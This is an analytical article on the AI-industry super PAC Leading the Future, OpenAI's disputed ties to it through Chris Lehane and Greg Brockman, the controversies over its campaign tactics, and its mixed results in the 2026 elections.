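When the group launched, The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane had taken part in "initial conversations earlier in the year" with Brockman and Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs. The Journal's full sentence, as quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter highly critical of OpenAI, says the talks were about the need to help shape industry-friendly policies and doesn't mention a super PAC. Gizmodo later credited the Journal with reporting that Lehane joined early conversations about founding the super PAC, which goes slightly further than the original.

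OpenAI has since confirmed a more direct connection. A spokesperson said that Lehane was "consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year," according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. This is strong evidence that he had some role, because it comes from his employer while the company was trying to distance itself from the group. The size of that role is unclear, since "consulted" could mean anything from one phone call to months of planning.

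The same article, referring to earlier reporting, says Lehane was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its two party arms and Build American AI. This is plausible but less certain, because the article does not say who described the advice. It is also hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that OpenAI has not "been involved with" Build American AI. Both could be true if Lehane advised in a personal capacity, which is how OpenAI describes the Brockmans' donations.

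Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles think Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the group, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. Lehane could well have recommended him, since both had worked for the crypto industry. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate whom OpenAI subpoenaed, says the two worked closely together. But Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest funders and would have known Vlasto's work without Lehane's help. The lack of a denial is also weak evidence, particularly when both organizations answered the reporter on other points.

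Some critics go much further. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, calls Leading the Future Lehane's "brainchild." Calvin points to its similarity to Fairshake, which he says Lehane "effectively created." The two are similar, but that is poor evidence of who designed Leading the Future, because Vlasto and Andreessen Horowitz had both been part of Fairshake and either could have brought the model with them.

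### Lehane's own account

Lehane discussed Leading the Future in interviews with Wired, WP Intelligence and Punchbowl in the spring of 2026. He told Wired he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way," according to Transformer. He also said he was "not involved" in running the group and wanted to "let them be their own independent outside thing."

Wired reported that Lehane "helped set up" the group. That is consistent with his account, which mostly covers the period after the launch. His description of his advice to Brockman is harder to assess, because no public record shows what the two men discussed. Brockman and his wife gave the group $25 million less than three weeks after the launch, so even general advice could have mattered a great deal.

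Lehane also criticized the group, telling WP Intelligence that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics." Around this time, Wired revealed that Build American AI was behind a campaign that offered influencers money to present Chinese AI as a threat. Despite his public criticism, Lehane told Wired that he had given Leading the Future no feedback on its efforts since it launched.

Lehane had good reason to play down his role in Leading the Future. An OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff had pressed Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May. His account may still be true, but his word alone isn't enough to establish that.

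### Whether Lehane directs the group

There is no published evidence that Lehane has chosen candidates, approved advertisements or controlled the budget since Leading the Future launched, and helping to set up the group does not show that he directs it. He is not among the donors named in the filings. Leading the Future says that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make all decisions about candidates, policy and operations.

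The best evidence against that statement comes from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. When Transformer asked how he divided the work with Moffatt, Vlasto and Lehane, Leamer replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. This suggests that the two leaders take more outside direction than the group admits. Leamer had also named OpenAI as a funder, which the company denies. But he did not describe a role for Lehane, even though Transformer had asked about him.

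Lehane could still have influence without a formal position. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that he understood Lehane could "kill" Leading the Future in its current form, and asked people to correct him if he was wrong. Obsolete points out that nobody did, but silence on social media is weak evidence, and later events count against the claim. The network kept spending through October after Brockman, a much more important backer than Lehane, dropped his second gift. Its largest donors, Andreessen and Horowitz, do not work for OpenAI and have no obvious reason to take orders from Lehane.

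## Criticism of OpenAI's ties to Leading the Future, and the response, 2026

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future began attacking Alex Bores in November 2025. Its first million dollars or so bought ads that ran so often he saw them on TV at his neighborhood deli, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Molly White, who tracks the industry's election spending, thought the real audience was other politicians. She said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but defeating him could send a message to other candidates.

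The attacks also brought Bores allies. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Fortune (2026) had earlier put the total from pro-safety groups at $19 million. Sledge (2026), who analyzed election filings for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks together. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.2 million leaves about $13 million for Public First. On any of these figures, Bores's AI-funded supporters spent well over what Leading the Future did.

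Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in the primary on June 23, 2026, also favors AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him close to winning. This is plausible, but Public First's millions must have helped too, and the two effects are hard to separate. Vlasto did not claim credit for Bores's defeat. He said Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

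### Influencers, AI "journalists" and anonymous accounts

Critics objected at least as much to the methods of Build American AI and its contractors. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, learned of the group's campaign about Chinese AI when someone offered her money to join it. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, according to her Wired article, as quoted in Obsolete. The agency running the campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto, according to Transformer. Neither Obsolete nor Transformer reports a denial from the group.

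A week before Lorenz's article, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said a vendor had used the news platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

Lorenz and Johnston then connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that took opposite sides of the AI debate. One was called "Doomers are dumb," and the other, "John Doomer," posed as an opponent of AI and shared violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle. People associated with the super PAC had blamed similar rhetoric for attacks on Sam Altman's property. In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple anonymous accounts.

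That admission establishes where the accounts came from, but not who asked for them. The group may not have known what its vendors were doing in either case, but it had to give the same explanation twice within weeks, which at best shows poor supervision.

A separate complaint concerns how the network pays its vendors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says American Mission has reported spending $17.4 million through one new Delaware company and Think Big $21.3 million through another. In May the Campaign Legal Center alleged that this illegally hides which consultants and advertisers the committees use. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC has too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

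### Whether the group acts for OpenAI

These tactics embarrassed OpenAI because many people assumed the group was working for it. They assumed this mainly because of Greg Brockman. He described the couple's $25 million donation to the group as personal, but he told Wired in February that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission, according to Obsolete. Those donations also included $25 million to Donald Trump's super PAC.

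Brockman's remark is good evidence of his motive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI approved the gifts or had any say in how the group spent them. Theodore Schleifer, a New York Times reporter, has argued that an executive's personal donation lets a company "have it both ways," disowning the money or taking credit for it when convenient.

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, went further on May 3, texting Transformer that "four separate entities" funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them." But Leading the Future said that none of its organizations had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

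Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. He also wrote that Leading the Future funds his group, Build American AI, so he could have been counting the super PAC's donors as the group's own. The super PAC's filings are consistent with this, since they list the Brockmans but not the company. But the filings don't show whether OpenAI gave directly to Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. Even if Leamer meant Brockman, he apparently saw Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

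Some congressional offices may also have taken Leading the Future's positions to be OpenAI's. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that they routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. His account is secondhand, but it gets some support from Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI researcher who welcomed the company's June statement as something to show congressional staff. Such confusion means the group could benefit from OpenAI's name even when the company disagreed with it, though it does not prove that OpenAI directs the group.

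On June 1, OpenAI tried to end the confusion with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It also said it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations," and added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It criticized astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

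The super PACs' filings support the claim about donations, which is the easiest to check. The claim about direction is harder to verify. OpenAI's statement also omits Lehane's part in setting up the group, which makes it less candid than it looks. In May a spokesperson had told Wired that OpenAI had given the group no funding "or any other support," which is true only if Lehane's advice doesn't count as the company's.

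OpenAI's defenders also point to differences over policy. An employee who posts under the name Roon wrote that Leading the Future and OpenAI's global affairs team hold "entirely opposite views on certain issues." By the summer this was partly true, since OpenAI was praising the RAISE Act as a model while the super PAC was spending millions against the act's sponsor. But in 2025 both wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The later disagreement is evidence that OpenAI did not control the group in 2026, but it is weaker evidence about 2025, when Brockman made his gift.

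Anthropic's tie to Public First is more direct in one respect, because the company itself gave $20 million to a nonprofit in that network. According to Sledge, Anthropic donated on the condition that the money not go toward elections. Nobody has shown that OpenAI made a comparable gift to Leading the Future. On the public evidence, OpenAI's president provided much of the group's funding, but the company did not run it.

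### Pressure from OpenAI's staff

Some OpenAI employees also wanted more distance from the group. Before the June statement, some raised concerns with the global affairs team about the super PAC and the company's own lobbying, one employee told Transformer. At the May meeting with Lehane, employees asked OpenAI to clarify the relationship. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for staff on June 1. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC.

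Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time." Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. The public learned of the change only on September 30, when The New York Times published the message, according to Stan. The Brockmans and the super PAC declined to comment to the Times.

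Semafor's headline credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down. His message partly supports this, because he apologized to them for the distraction. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favors stronger AI rules, also said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind, though the group had an interest in claiming victory.

Employees' objections probably helped keep Brockman from giving again, but they may not have caused the initial delay. In February, Leading the Future told the Times that his second gift would arrive in the first quarter. The quarter ended without it, more than a month before the May meeting. Staff may have complained earlier, or Brockman may already have had doubts. He told The Wall Street Journal in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

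Some employees also committed their own money to the other side. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. Workers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. These sums were small compared with Brockman's $25 million, but they made it harder to treat his views as those of OpenAI's staff.

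### The endorsements of the RAISE Act and SB 315

In the weeks around OpenAI's statement, the network's public positions moved closer to OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois safety bill, shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. Transformer contrasted this with the network's preemption campaign the year before.

OpenAI's influence is one possible explanation for Leading the Future's endorsement of the two bills, and the donors' positions give it some support. Andreessen Horowitz had long opposed state AI laws, and another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both bills. If Leading the Future had simply been following Andreessen Horowitz, its largest funder, it would have had little reason to endorse them.

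However, the endorsements have other good explanations. The network gave up very little by making them, because the RAISE Act was already law and the Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315. The network could also support a few similar state laws while wanting a federal law to replace them, as OpenAI does. It was under attack for opposing regulation, so it had its own reasons to soften its message.

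Spending is a better test than endorsements, and it changed much less. The network kept backing candidates who opposed strict AI rules. If OpenAI had real power over the group, it should have gotten more than two late endorsements. The change may have been meant to keep Brockman happy while he was still a possible donor, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### Whether Fairshake's method worked for AI

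Like Fairshake, Leading the Future backed candidates of both parties, and its advertisements could send conflicting political messages. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as someone who "fought back against MAGA," while the network's Republican campaign in Texas called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior."

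The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake's method doesn't suit AI, and calls Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance." Fairshake succeeded, she says, because most voters paid no attention to crypto, so politicians would lose few votes by giving way to the industry and gain few by resisting it. Americans increasingly care about AI, so an attack funded by AI companies can help its target.

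Piper published this the day before Bores lost, so her headline was premature about that race. Her reasoning holds up better, since it fits both Bores's narrow loss and Lasher's own support for regulation. Leading the Future described a different aim, one it could achieve without frightening anyone. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in the summer that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions."

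After the New York primary, the AI networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

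The 5% figure is weaker evidence of retreat than it seems. The primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, so a group that wants allies in Congress should spend early. Fairshake also finished 2024 with a large reserve. But Leading the Future had a second reason to avoid attention. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, and people don't always predict their own votes accurately, so the true effect is probably smaller.

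The network did poorly in close races in November. The figures below come from Sataua, except North Carolina's, which comes from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by Leading the Future's network | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
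| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |

The AI industry spent more on Graham's race than on any other competitive general election. White puts the spending at nearly $4.1 million, somewhat below Sataua's figure. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, used the issue against her, calling her "Data Center Darline," and won by more than four points. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters elsewhere rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night.

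Graham might have lost without the AI money or the data center ads, since Democrats also won Senate races in Iowa, Kansas and Texas. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then had pro-AI records. That figure means little without a count of the Republicans with similar records who kept their seats. Public First also had losses, including in Florida, where it spent $857,000 on Moskowitz's Republican opponent.

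Fairshake's results are a useful check on Piper's argument. The crypto industry spent $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Crypto is still a minor issue for most voters, so public concern about AI can't be the whole reason the method did badly in 2026. A bad year for Republicans hurt both industries, and Fairshake's high win rate in 2024 had depended partly on backing likely winners.

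Leading the Future helped some allies win primaries, and those in safe seats may be useful to it for years. It was much less successful at frightening opponents. Lasher campaigned on AI safety after watching what happened to Bores. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race the same week while criticizing AI super PAC money. Other politicians may have kept quiet out of fear, which would be hard to detect. But by October even Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
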